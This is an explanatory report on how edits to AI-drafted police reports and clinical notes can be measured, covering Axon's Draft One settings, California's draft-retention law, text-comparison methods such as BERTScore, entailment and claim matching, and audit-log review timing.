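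A redline does not show which changes matter, but some legal rules sort contract changes by their consequences. The US government's purchasing rules have long defined an "administrative change" as one that does not affect the parties' substantive rights, such as a new address for the paying office. The Uniform Commercial Code, which most American states have adopted for sales of goods, distinguishes new terms in a merchant's acceptance that "materially alter" the deal from those that do not. Under its official comments, a clause removing standard warranties is material, while one charging reasonable interest on overdue invoices normally is not.

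A law firm could code redlines this way, but its coders would have to read the whole contract. Changing one word in the definition of "affiliate" affects every clause that uses the term, and a coder who sees only the changed sentence would count it as one small edit.

There is very little evidence on how lawyers edit AI drafts. The best-known experiments measured the quality of the finished work and the time it took, but not how much of the AI's text participants changed. For *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz had 60 law students complete legal tasks with and without GPT-4. Schwarcz and colleagues tested newer tools with 127 students in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). There appears to be no published legal counterpart to the 713 edit units that Guo and colleagues coded at Irvine, or to the vendor figures from a million clinical notes. Client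 confidentiality probably explains part of the gap, because few firms can share their drafts with researchers.

### How Draft One produces a police report

Police reports are the other main kind of legal document that AI systems now draft. The most closely documented product is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells Tasers and body cameras. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can request a draft. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length between about 200 and 800 words. The software suggests missing details, and the officer can type or dictate notes.

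A language model, which Axon has identified as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, turns the transcript and notes into a narrative without using the video. Where a detail is missing, it leaves a bracketed placeholder that begins with "INSERT". The officer reads a preview and either discards it or inserts it into the report for editing.

The transcript and recording appear beside the draft, and officers can check it against both if they have permission to play the recording. By default, people in a user role newly created by a department can read the transcript but can't view or hear the footage. An officer with that setting can't replay the audio to check whether "now" in the transcript should be "not", and has to rely on memory.

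The officer's notes also complicate later audits, because Axon does not store them. For example, an officer might type that the driver smelled of alcohol, and the model might include this in the draft. An auditor who compares the draft with the audio would find no support for the statement and might conclude that the software made it up.

### Settings that require officers to edit or sign

Officers must type their names under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits and believe it is accurate. Departments can reword the statement. Axon lets an officer copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before having to sign.

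The system won't accept a report that still contains a placeholder, so a draft with a placeholder can never match its final version. Every such report counts as edited, even if the officer only deleted the brackets, which lowers the unedited share.

Departments can also switch on a minimum change requirement, the clearest example of an edit rate used as a rule. They choose a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the draft's words. If an officer changes less than that, the system either blocks the report or only warns the officer, depending on the setting. Axon lists what counts as a change but gives no formula. The table applies Axon's list to a 400-word draft with a 20% threshold, or 80 words, assuming each affected word counts once.

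| What the officer does | Words counted | Meets the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects "now armed" to "not armed" | 1 | No |
| Deletes planted errors and nothing else | 0 | No |
| Moves an accurate 80-word paragraph to the end | 80 | Yes |
| Deletes 80 words of accurate detail | 80 | Yes |
| Replaces placeholders with 80 words of observations | 80 | Yes |

The rule rewards the behaviour in the last row, which is what a department would want. But it rewards moving a paragraph just as much, and it rejects a report even when the officer has corrected its only fault. If a department blocks reports with an edit rate below 20%, all its Draft One reports will have an edit rate of at least 20%, whether the drafts were good or bad.

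The planted errors come from another optional setting, which adds absurd sentences after the officer inserts the draft. One of Axon's examples is about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. The officer can't copy or submit the text until these sentences are gone, so officers will have removed all of them from any filed report. The number of times officers tried to submit a report with a planted error still in it would be more informative, but Axon's list of audit log entries does not include failed attempts.

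An officer who skims a report can notice a mention of a squirrel and still miss a wrong "not". The setting also seems unpopular. The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties organisation, quotes Axon's chief executive describing feedback on it as "not-great". Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) discusses a *Mother Jones* investigation, based on government documents, which found that departments were turning safeguards off and that many did not disclose their use of AI.

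### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation found

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One kept neither the first draft nor any later version. The draft disappeared once the officer pasted it into the report and closed the window. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and their lawyers.

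The audit logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed a setting, but not what the officer had edited. Many departments couldn't list their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that the reports were "not searchable". The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office required a disclosure in each report, so it could search for the product's name, and it found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon was tracking the reports itself, and exported a list for a Colorado department that had struggled to make one.

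EFF opposes using AI to write police reports, and its claim that Axon set out to avoid accountability goes further than its claim about storage. The storage claim is well supported by the manager's own words and by Axon's product page, which advertised an event history "without storing the draft itself".

Another Axon employee defended the practice by comparing it with word processing, where nobody expects an officer to save every version. The comparison would be fair if the officer had written the first version, but Axon's Draft One software writes it, so the officer's contribution is the difference between that draft and the final report. In a published reply to an inquiry, Axon says that its safeguards make the use of Draft One "visible at every stage" and that controls keep officers involved. That answers the complaint about undisclosed use, at least where departments leave the disclosures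 on, but a record that an officer used AI doesn't show which words the officer changed.

In a quality study, Axon compared 59 reports that officers wrote alone with 59 that began in Draft One. According to the company, experts rated the second group at least as highly. But the experts rated finished reports, which officers had already edited, so this study also can't show whether the drafts were excellent or the officers fixed poor ones.

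### California's law on keeping the first draft

When officers write an official report wholly or partly with AI, California's *Penal Code section 13663* requires their department to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. The report must also name the program, state that AI helped to write it, and carry the officer's signature verifying that the facts are true. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that created the statute, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*.

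The department must also keep an audit trail for the same period, identifying at least the person who used the AI and any footage used to produce the report. The statute doesn't require a record of edits, or of when the officer opened and signed the draft. An early version of the bill in the California Legislature's records would have required departments to keep every draft before the final report. Under the law as passed, an auditor can calculate edit distance or retention but can't trace the changes in between.

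In July, EFF had argued that Draft One, as designed, could not comply with the bill. Axon then announced a setting, due in December 2025, that saves the original draft. It is off by default, so a California department has to turn it on. A second setting deletes saved drafts along with the footage, and Axon warns departments not to use it if they must keep reports longer than evidence.

An analyst who compares a saved draft with the filed report has to allow for text that Axon adds after generating the draft. The default acknowledgement, which departments can add as a footer, is 54 words. In a comparison with a 200-word draft, it would look like a 27% addition even if the officer changed nothing. Planted errors don't affect the comparison, because the saved copy omits them and the officer has removed them from the report.

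It is less clear what counts as the first draft. An officer who finds the preview too long can ask for a shorter one before inserting it. The statute defines the first draft as the initial text produced solely by AI, which suggests the long version, but the officer edits the short one. Comparing the long version with the report would count the software's cuts as the officer's deletions. Axon says it saves the "initial version" that the officer reviewed before inserting it, which does not settle which version is the first draft.

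The section sets no penalty and gives no agency the job of checking compliance. Outsiders can't easily check either because, according to EFF, California exempts police narratives from public disclosure. A defendant's lawyer may be able to obtain a draft through the courts, but a researcher would probably need a department's cooperation. Utah also passed a law in 2025, SB 180, but it deals with disclosure and with officers certifying that they have checked a report, so a department can comply and still delete the draft.

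### When the draft no longer exists

ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports on two rulings by Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona. In a domestic disturbance case, he found probable cause for the misdemeanour allegations but gave the Draft One narrative limited weight because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed. In a drink-driving case involving another product, Truleo, he released the suspect. He could not tell whether the officer or the AI had written the factual allegations, and the officer's original account was not in the file.

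A system-authored share would have only partly answered the commissioner. A court that knows 80% of a report came from the software still can't tell who wrote the sentence about the suspect's speech or balance without comparing the AI draft with the final report. In Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, similarly advised departments to be ready to prove how a report was created.

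Axon can learn something about edits even when a department can't. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a project in which a language model compares drafts with submitted reports, removes personal details and stores a summary of the changes. One sample summary reads, in part, "Addition of evidence and chain of custody". This shows what the edit was about, but nobody can check whether the summary is right, or whether the officer was correcting a mistake, without the two texts. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a related project that infers each department's preferred style from pairs of drafts and reports, and deletes its copies within six hours.

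After a police department deletes the AI draft of a report, it can still time its officers and ask them what they changed, but it can't measure their edits. If it starts keeping drafts now, it can measure edits from its next report onward, though not in reports whose drafts are already deleted.

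## Language models that separate changed meaning from rewording

Human coding is too slow to use on every note, but a program can estimate whether the meaning changed if the hospital has kept both versions. It can compare numerical representations of the texts, test whether each text implies the other, match the individual facts in them, or have a language model label each edit. A good method would detect a change of meaning in Final A, where the clinician corrected the metoprolol dose from 25 to 50 mg, but not in Final B, where the clinician rewrote the note in shorthand without changing the dose.

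### Embeddings and BERTScore

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or more, that a neural network produces from a piece of text. Training gives similar lists to texts with similar content. A program can treat each list as an arrow and measure how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way. Final A should score very close to 1, because 14 of its 15 words are the same as the draft's and the other replaces one number with another.

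BERTScore, which Tianyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a language model to give each word a vector that depends on the words around it. It pairs each word of the final version with the draft word whose vector is most similar, then averages the similarities. It repeats this from the draft to the final version and combines the two averages.

Suppose identical words score 1, "50" scores 0.80 against "25", and each piece of shorthand scores 0.95 against the words it replaced. These values are invented, and they assume that the network matches the shorthand to the original words almost perfectly. Averaging over the words of each final version gives Final A a score of (14 + 0.80) ÷ 15, or 0.987, and Final B a score of (9 + 4 × 0.95) ÷ 13, or 0.985. Because Final B scores lower, any cut-off that flags the changed dose would also flag the harmless shorthand.

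Published work supports this concern. Michael Hanna and Ondřej Bojar found in 2021 that BERTScore detects changes to important content words but is less sensitive to small errors, especially when the two texts are similar in wording or style. A corrected draft is usually very similar to the original. *FLAWS* (2025) tests whether language models can find errors inserted into scientific papers, which requires matching the passage a model identifies with the passage that contains the error. It uses a word-level edit distance for this, rejecting cosine similarity between embeddings as insufficient.

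Measures of shared wording can also miss changes in meaning. *MindCopilot* (2026), which evaluates how people write with language models, includes examples in which ROUGE and BLEU scores barely drop when a scientific claim is too strong. Another example uses compression distance, which is low when two texts reuse the same strings of characters. A correction changes the reasoning in a sentence, but the distance is tiny because the two versions look alike. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the measures fail.

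Even an accurate similarity score would give only one number for the whole note, without showing what content changed. Guo and colleagues make this criticism of both overlap and embedding scores. Embeddings are more useful for preparing the texts, for example by pairing a rewritten sentence with its original.

### Lexical, semantic and clinical distances

*A Framework to Monitor Editing of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Documentation* (Garcia-Agundez and colleagues, 2026) uses lexical, semantic and clinical edit distances. In general, a lexical distance measures changes in wording, a semantic distance measures changes in meaning (often with embeddings), and a clinical distance measures changes in medical content. A hospital could calculate several of these distances for each note and compare them.

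Together, the three could distinguish the metoprolol notes. Final A should have a low lexical distance and a high clinical one, provided the clinical distance includes doses. Final B should have the reverse. But Jeong and colleagues note that such distances do not describe the content that changed. A high clinical distance would therefore be a reason to read a note, but the reader would still have to find the correction.

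### Two-way entailment

An *entailment model* takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A detailed statement can imply a vaguer one without the reverse being true, so a program has to run the test in both directions to check whether an edit changed the meaning.

| Does the draft imply the final version? | Does the final version imply the draft? | Likely edit |
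|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Rewording |
| Yes | No | Detail removed, or a claim weakened |
| No | Yes | Detail added, or a claim strengthened |
| No | No | Content replaced or contradicted |

Final A belongs in the last row because the instructions to start 25 mg and to start 50 mg don't imply each other, however similar the sentences look. Final B belongs in the first row if the model correctly interprets "BID" as twice a day. A strict model might still classify "RTC" (return to clinic) as a change in meaning, because a follow-up can take place by phone.

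Changing "due to diabetes" to "likely due to diabetes" belongs in the second row because the draft implies the edited version but not vice versa. The method usefully separates this edit from rewording, but puts it in the same row as deleting an irrelevant detail.

Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a real case that would suit this test. Her slides appear with John Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk for an April 2026 workshop of the US National Academies. She and a patient had decided to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Correcting "Continue" to "Stop" changes one word and reverses the instruction, so entailment should fail in both directions.

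In 2018 Aakanksha Naik and colleagues built stress tests for entailment models, and strong models of the time lost much of their accuracy on numbers, antonyms and added negation. Newer models may do much better, but a hospital shouldn't assume that they do. It can test a model by taking a few hundred sentences from its own notes, changing a dose, a "not" or a drug name in each, and counting how many changes the model flags.

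The test set should also include harmless changes, such as the Irvine clinician's replacement of "Lexapro" with "escitalopram". A model that doesn't know these are the same drug will report a change of treatment. In 2024, Jack Gallifant and colleagues swapped brand and generic names in medical exam questions, and language models' accuracy fell by 1% to 10%.

Long notes are also harder to compare, because many entailment models were trained on pairs of single sentences. A program has to split the notes into sentences and match those in the draft with those in the reviewed version. A sentence the reviewer added has no match, so the program has to check it against the whole draft, where the same fact may be spread over several sentences.

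### Matching claims

Claim-based checking avoids pairing sentences by breaking both texts into smaller statements:

1. A language model splits each version into *atomic claims*, each containing one fact.
2. For each claim in the final version, an entailment model or a language model looks for the same fact in the draft.
3. The program repeats the search in the other direction.
4. It counts the claims that appear in both versions, only in the draft, or only in the final version.

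The metoprolol draft might produce five claims: the patient reports no chest pain, the patient should start metoprolol, the metoprolol dose is 25 mg, the patient should take it twice a day, and follow-up is in two weeks. Final A keeps four of them, loses one and adds one. Final B keeps all five.

These counts depend on how the model splits the text. Jeong and colleagues treat a drug and its dosage as one clinical detail. Under that rule, the metoprolol draft has only three claims and Final A keeps two of them, so its score falls from 80% to 67% for the same correction. Smaller claims can also lose their context. If the model writes "the dose is 25 mg" without naming the drug, the claim may match the dose of another medicine in the note. A simpler program that matches only medical terms would find metoprolol in both versions and miss the changed dose.

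Counting claims can also exaggerate a single fault. In the same workshop slides, Jodyn Platt shows an AI draft that reports that a patient has no pain when lifting her leg to get into a car, then repeats the statement for a bus, a motorcycle, a kayak, a barge and more than thirty other forms of transport. A clinician could delete the repetition in one edit, but a claim count would record more than thirty deletions. A hospital measuring how often drafts go wrong should count the repetition as one fault.

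### EditJudge

Seegmiller and colleagues developed EditJudge, a claim-matching method for replies to patients. It estimates how much a clinician would have to change a draft to turn it into a reply that an expert wrote separately. No clinician actually edits the draft.

The program splits the expert's reply into sentences. For each one, a language model either finds the matching content in the draft, which counts as an expected match, or answers that there is none, which counts as an expected addition. Whatever remains unmatched in the draft counts as an expected deletion. The score is:

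edit-F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

With 6 matches, 2 additions and 2 deletions, edit-F1 is 12 ÷ 16, or 0.75. Combining precision and recall gives the same number. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and recall is the share of the expert's reply that the draft already contains. Both are 6 of 8 here.

If the draft metoprolol note were treated as a reply and the final version as the expert's text, the dose sentence in Final A should have no match in the draft. That gives 2 matches, 1 addition and 1 deletion, for an edit-F1 of 0.67. Final B should score 1, because each of its sentences matches one in the draft despite the different wording.

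Seegmiller and colleagues describe edit-F1 as the expected reduction in the clinician's editing load, assuming that additions and deletions take equal effort. The size of the reduction depends on what editing the draft is compared with. With the 6, 2 and 2 above, the clinician makes 4 changes. That is 75% fewer than the 16 needed to delete the whole draft and write the reply from scratch, but only 50% fewer than the 8 additions needed when starting from a blank box.

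A draft can have a positive edit-F1 and still need more edits than writing the reply from scratch. Suppose an expert's reply has 4 sentences and the draft has 14, with one sentence in common. Edit-F1 is 0.11, but correcting the draft takes 13 deletions and 3 additions, while writing the reply from scratch takes 4 additions. The researchers found similar results with 300 real patient messages, where three small models without special instructions or training averaged a precision of 0.07, a recall of 0.26 and an edit-F1 of 0.10. Deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one, but the clinician still has to read it first.

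The matching itself seems reliable. Seegmiller and colleagues tested ten versions of the matching model and chose a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, which agreed with expert annotators 96% of the time. That figure includes easy cases where a sentence plainly has no match. The model's choices of which content matched had a 92% overlap with the experts' choices.

Neither percentage shows whether clinicians would make the predicted edits. For the 300 messages, paid experts wrote the replies without the time pressure of a clinic, following themes such as empathy, symptom questions and contingency planning. A busy clinician may leave a polite, accurate sentence in a draft even if the expert would not have written it. EditJudge would count that sentence as a deletion, so it probably predicts more edits than clinicians would make. EditJudge also treats the expert's reply as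 the standard, though another expert might have written something different. Seegmiller and colleagues therefore collected replies from three experts to each of 40 partly synthetic messages and compared those replies with one another in the same way.

EditJudge has a second, looser score that measures only whether the draft and the reply cover the same themes. The small models scored 0.58 on this, far above their 0.10 for content. The theme score can miss a change in dose, because "start 25 mg" and "start 50 mg" would both count as medical planning.

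### Having a language model extract and label edits

The fourth method comes closest to human coding. A language model reads both versions, lists the edits and labels each one. Jeong and colleagues first did this with GPT-4o on the assessment and plan sections of their 30,000 real encounters. The model gave each *atomic edit* a tag such as "factual error" or "omission" and described what the clinician seemed to intend.

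The researchers then grouped edits by the embeddings of these descriptions. This isolated changes of meaning better than grouping by embeddings of the notes, which also reflect surface changes. But a description of intent is only a guess, because the edited text doesn't show why a clinician added a hedge.

Jeong and colleagues built a GPT-5.5 tagger for discharge summaries. It extracts the atomic edits and answers the three questions in their scheme, and it also reads the patient's earlier notes. For Final A, it should return one clinical edit that corrects a fact, and for Final B, one non-clinical edit covering all the shorthand.

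They compared the tagger's labels with experts' judgements. The row on grounding covers edits to drafts from one of the three models they tested.

| Question | Tagger agreed with experts | Experts all agreed with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical? | 75% (18 of 24 edits) | 84% (21 of 25 edits) |
| Grounded or ungrounded? | 78% (117 of 150 edits) | 63% (149 of 236 claims) |
| Global or personal? | 52% (13 of 25 edits) | 64% (16 of 25 edits) |

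For the last question, the tagger did little better than chance. The experts often disagreed too, which suggests that the label is part of the problem. A hospital shouldn't use the tagger to decide whether an edit reflects one doctor's taste.

An accuracy of 75% on the first question can badly distort the totals. Suppose 100 of 1,000 edits are clinical, the other 900 are stylistic, and the tagger is right 75% of the time for both kinds. It labels 75 of the clinical edits correctly and mislabels 225 of the stylistic edits as clinical. The hospital would report 300 clinical edits, three times the true number, and three quarters of them would be stylistic.

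If the hospital knows the tagger's error rates, it can correct the total:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of clinical edits found − false alarm rate)

In the example, (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ (0.75 − 0.25) gives the true share, 10%. But if the hospital put the false alarm rate at 30% instead of 25%, the same formula would give zero. A test on 24 edits can't reliably distinguish those two rates, since a result of 18 out of 24 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 53% to 90%.

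The sample behind the table's percentages also includes only edits that the tagger found. A hospital can catch missed edits by running an ordinary diff first and requiring the model to assign every changed word to an edit. It can then apply the listed edits to the draft and check that the result matches the final version.

This test is also partly circular, because GPT-5.5 both simulated the clinicians' edits to the discharge summaries and tagged them, and a model may find edits in its own style easier to recognise. When Jeong and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to filter the edits instead, their main findings about training largely held. A quirk of one model is therefore less likely to explain those findings, but the comparison doesn't measure how accurately either model would tag a real clinician's edits.

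### Agreement with the draft, the recording and the truth

A hospital can use any of the four methods to check whether the final version means the same as the draft. If it uses a transcript of the visit in place of the draft, it can check whether the final version agrees with what people said. Neither comparison establishes what is true. In the metoprolol example, the clinician wanted the patient to take 50 mg but may have said either dose aloud.

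| Compared with | Final A (50 mg) | Final B (25 mg) |
|---|---|---|
| The draft | Different | Same |
| The recording, if the clinician said "fifty" | Supported | Contradicted |
| The recording, if the clinician said "twenty-five" | Contradicted | Supported |
| What the clinician decided | Right | Wrong |

If the clinician said "twenty-five" and changed the dose after checking the chart, both automated comparisons favor the wrong note.

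In Melbourne, Akhlaghi and colleagues kept the transcript, the uncorrected AI note and the corrected note for each visit, which is enough for the first two comparisons. Any word the software misheard will also be wrong in the transcript, so the recording is still the better source.

For a discharge summary, the source is the patient's earlier notes. Jeong and colleagues tested their grounding labels using clinicians' judgements of whether those notes supported each claim in a summary. But the earlier notes can be wrong. Lee warns that an AI system summarising a record will treat an old scribe error as confirmed history. A program that compares the new summary with the old note would then rate the error as well supported.

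Agreement with a clinician's version can also be misleading, because clinicians add facts that the model never had and the model could write the same facts by guessing. Jeong and colleagues point out that measures based on a clinician's text may not penalise details that match it but have no support in the notes the model received. They recommend checking separately whether a draft agrees with the clinician's text and whether the source notes support it.

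If Yazdany had signed "Continue tacrolimus" unchanged, every comparison with the draft would have shown perfect agreement. A comparison with the recording would have revealed the error if she had told the patient to stop the drug. If she had made that decision only after the patient left, the error would have been found only by asking her.

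## Review time and keystrokes from audit logs

When a clinician signs a draft unchanged, comparing the two texts doesn't show whether the clinician read it. Record systems log when a user opens and signs a note, so the time the clinician spent on the draft may provide some evidence.

### What the logs contain

American hospitals keep audit logs mainly for privacy. According to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, the security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires them. The logs were designed to show privacy officers who opened a patient's record and when, not whether that person read it carefully.

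A typical audit log entry records the user, the patient, the action and the time. *How are medical students using the Electronic Health Record (EHR)?* lists reviewing charts, looking up laboratory results, placing orders and writing notes among the actions that Epic logs. The study analysed about 6.2 million entries from 4,783 working days of students and doctors at a teaching hospital, or roughly 1,300 entries per person per day. The researchers excluded days on which someone had opened more than 30 patients' charts, because that person might have been working on research or quality improvement projects.

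Some software also records scrolling, mouse clicks and typing. Without these records, the log of a ten-minute review may contain only entries for opening and signing the document.

### Active time and the idle cut-off

The simplest measure is *elapsed time*, from opening the draft to signing it, but this includes any interruptions. Analysts therefore often estimate *active time* by adding up the gaps between consecutive logged events and treating long gaps as idle. The *idle cut-off* is the longest gap that counts in full.

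Suppose the clinician who corrects the metoprolol dose leaves this log:

| Time | Event | Seconds since last event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Opens the draft | |
| 9:00:04 | Scrolls | 4 |
| 9:00:24 | Scrolls | 20 |
| 9:00:48 | Clicks on the dose | 24 |
| 9:00:50 | Changes 25 to 50 | 2 |
| 9:02:20 | Scrolls to the end | 90 |
| 9:02:23 | Signs | 3 |

Elapsed time is 143 seconds. Active time depends on the cut-off and on whether the analyst excludes gaps longer than the cut-off or counts them up to that limit.

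| Idle cut-off | Longer gaps dropped | Longer gaps counted up to the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 9 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 53 seconds | 83 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 53 seconds | 113 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 143 seconds | 143 seconds |

The same review therefore took from 9 to 143 seconds. Most of the difference comes from the 90-second gap, when the clinician may have been checking the new dose in a reference book or talking to a colleague about something unrelated.

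Published studies often don't say how they define active use. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review of the research, found 58 articles that measured active use, but only 34 described their definition or cited an article that did. Studies that relied on Epic's figures used its 5-second cut-off. Those that relied on Cerner, another large vendor, used a different method.

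Five seconds is a reasonable idle cut-off for typing but a poor one for reading. At 240 words a minute, a person reads 20 words in that time, so a clinician who reads a paragraph without touching the mouse or keyboard counts as idle for most of it. Someone who takes 100 seconds to read a note and scrolls every 20 seconds gets 25 seconds of active time if the analyst counts long gaps up to the cut-off, and none if the analyst drops them. A cut-off of several minutes counts phone calls as review. A hospital can at least publish its results at two or three cut-offs and use the same ones when comparing months.

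### Checks against direct observation

The standard check on an audit log is a time-motion study, in which an observer watches clinicians work and notes when they start and finish each task. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* describes one at Sutter Health, a health system in California. Observers timed steps in 101 patient visits, and the researchers compared the observed times with times derived from the log.

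Logged and observed times agreed well on average, with mean differences of −0.2 for physicians logging in and 0.3 for physicians logging off, apparently in minutes. The standard deviations were 1.5 and 1.9, so the two times could easily differ by a minute or two in a single visit. Differences of that size hardly affect an average over many visits, but they are too large to separate a 10-second review from a 100-second one. Some of the scatter may be observer error. The observers also missed the physician's log-in or log-off in more than a quarter of visits, while the log supplied every time point.

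Observers can also verify logging in and out more easily than reading. They can see that a clinician is facing a note on the screen, but not whether the clinician is reading it. A comparison with eye tracking would better test whether active time measures reading. The evidence from Sutter supports a more modest use of logs, which is to time the steps of a visit.

### Keystrokes

A keystroke count includes typing that the edit distance leaves out. Correcting the metoprolol dose might take four keystrokes, or at least 36 if the clinician deletes the sentence and retypes it. If the clinician changes the dose to 50 and then back to 25, the final version is identical to the draft, but the keystrokes show that someone edited the dose.

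Keystroke counts can also understate the size of an edit. Pasting a paragraph takes one keyboard shortcut, many clinicians use abbreviations that expand into standard text, and dictation needs no typing.

Keystroke counts are even harder to interpret in newer tools that let the reviewer tell a language model what to change. In *Editing with AI*, nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly, or giving instructions for the model to carry out. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced errors. A reviewer can change a hundred words by typing a ten-word instruction, and then has a new draft to check. A low keystroke count might mean that the tool saved work or that the reviewer didn't check the new draft.

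### The reading-speed test

Elapsed time can sometimes rule out a full reading. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. At 240 words a minute, or four words a second:

minimum reading time in seconds = words in the draft ÷ 4

| Draft | Time at 240 words a minute | Time at twice that speed |
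|---|---|---|
| Metoprolol draft (15 words) | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Note of 203 words, the median length in Melbourne | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Note of 400 words | 100 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Police narrative of 800 words, about the longest Draft One offers | 200 seconds | 100 seconds |

A clinician who signs a 400-word note 10 seconds after first seeing it did not read the whole note in that time. Doing so would require reading 2,400 words a minute, eight times the top of Brysbaert's usual range for reading speed, but 10 seconds is more than enough to read the 15-word metoprolol draft.

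The test has to use elapsed time, because with a 5-second idle cut-off, the clinician who spent 100 seconds reading and scrolling would appear to have taken 25 seconds or less and would fail.

Evaluators can also estimate review time when the draft no longer exists, as long as the log shows when the software produced it. Police departments whose logs record when an officer requested a Draft One narrative and when the officer signed the statement can compare the time between the two with the length of the filed report. That interval overstates review time because it includes the time the software took to write the draft. The filed report may also be longer or shorter than the draft.

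A clinician who fails the test may have a good explanation, such as having been at the visit and already knowing what happened. Familiar sentences take less effort to check, but a clinician who knows that the patient needs 50 mg still has to read the draft to find out that it says 25 mg.

Another possibility is that the clinician went straight to the risky lines, such as drugs, doses and the plan. If 300 of the 400 words are standard headings and old history, reading the other 100 takes 25 seconds. In 10 seconds the clinician could read 40 words, enough for a short medication list. This may be a sensible use of limited time, though the clinician would miss an invented symptom in the history.

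The clinician may also have read the draft earlier or elsewhere. Doctors often read a note on a phone between patients and sign it on a computer that evening. An analyst who times only the last opening will wrongly accuse them of signing without reading, so the test should add up the time the reviewer had the draft open across all sessions and devices. This total still misses time spent reading a printed copy or listening to a colleague read the draft aloud.

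Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because the clinician may have left the note open during a phone call or scrolled through it while talking to the next patient. Even when the clinician is paying attention, a review may take longer because the draft is longer. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a Google system that interviews patients and drafts a note for a primary care physician to edit. The physicians spent slightly longer on its drafts than on human clinicians' drafts, probably because the system's notes were wordier. Dividing review time by the number of words in the draft would adjust for length.

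### What timing studies have found

The early evidence comes from replies to patients. A 2024 study by Tai-Seale and colleagues from the University of California, San Diego, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, covered 10,679 replies and compared 25 physicians who got access to AI drafts immediately, 27 who got it later and 70 controls. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that in this study, physicians with access to drafts spent significantly longer reading and sent significantly longer replies, while the time they took to reply didn't change.

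One published example shows how drafts could add reading time. The software drafted 103 words about a patient's knee, elbow and test results, and the physician sent 59. At 240 words a minute, the draft alone would take 26 seconds to read. Current models are far better than the GPT-4 used in that study, but reviewers still have to read their drafts.

The Groningen researchers saw a similar trade-off. Clinicians who kept more than a tenth of the draft spent significantly less time writing than those who started from a blank box or deleted nearly everything. However, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports a longer interval between reading a message and acting on it, which left total time in the inbox about the same. A hospital that logged only writing time would have reported that the drafts saved time. Selection may also partly explain the shorter writing time, because clinicians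 chose which drafts to use and may have kept those for the easiest messages.

Some studies measure *turnaround*, the time between the patient's message and the reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* found that AI drafts cut turnaround by 6.76% in New York, although staff took slightly more steps in the inbox. At Columbia University's medical center, turnaround was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used the drafting tool, but 8.6% longer overall after the center introduced it, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*. Turnaround is a poor measure of review because it consists mostly of waiting. If a message arrives at 9 a.m. and the doctor spends 90 seconds on it at 2 p.m., turnaround is five hours, and reading the draft more carefully would barely change that.

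In the work by Poursoltan and colleagues that Xi summarises, edits involving clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but scheduling edits took the most time overall. As a hypothetical example, ten interpretation messages at four minutes each would take 40 minutes, while 90 scheduling messages at one minute each would take 90. A hospital that wants to save time should therefore start by giving the software access to the appointment calendar. A hospital that wants to know where doctors need to think should look at the interpretation messages, though these may take longer because the patient's question is hard rather than because the draft is bad.

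### Few edits without a time saving

A small study of reports for patients with chronic diseases suggests that reviewers can save no time even when they change little of a draft. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafted reports on whether patients were taking their medicines and monitoring their condition. Three physicians reviewed 24 of the reports on a page that showed each section of text beside a chart of the relevant data, so they could check claims at a glance. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the content (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 13.3%). They found a minor concern in one report, which the physician corrected, and no safety-critical faults.

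Writing such a report by hand typically takes at least 15 minutes. Yet the physicians rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant no different from writing by hand. The difference from 5 was not significant (P = .233). Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox", in which the physician remains responsible for every statement and so has to verify them all, including the correct ones.

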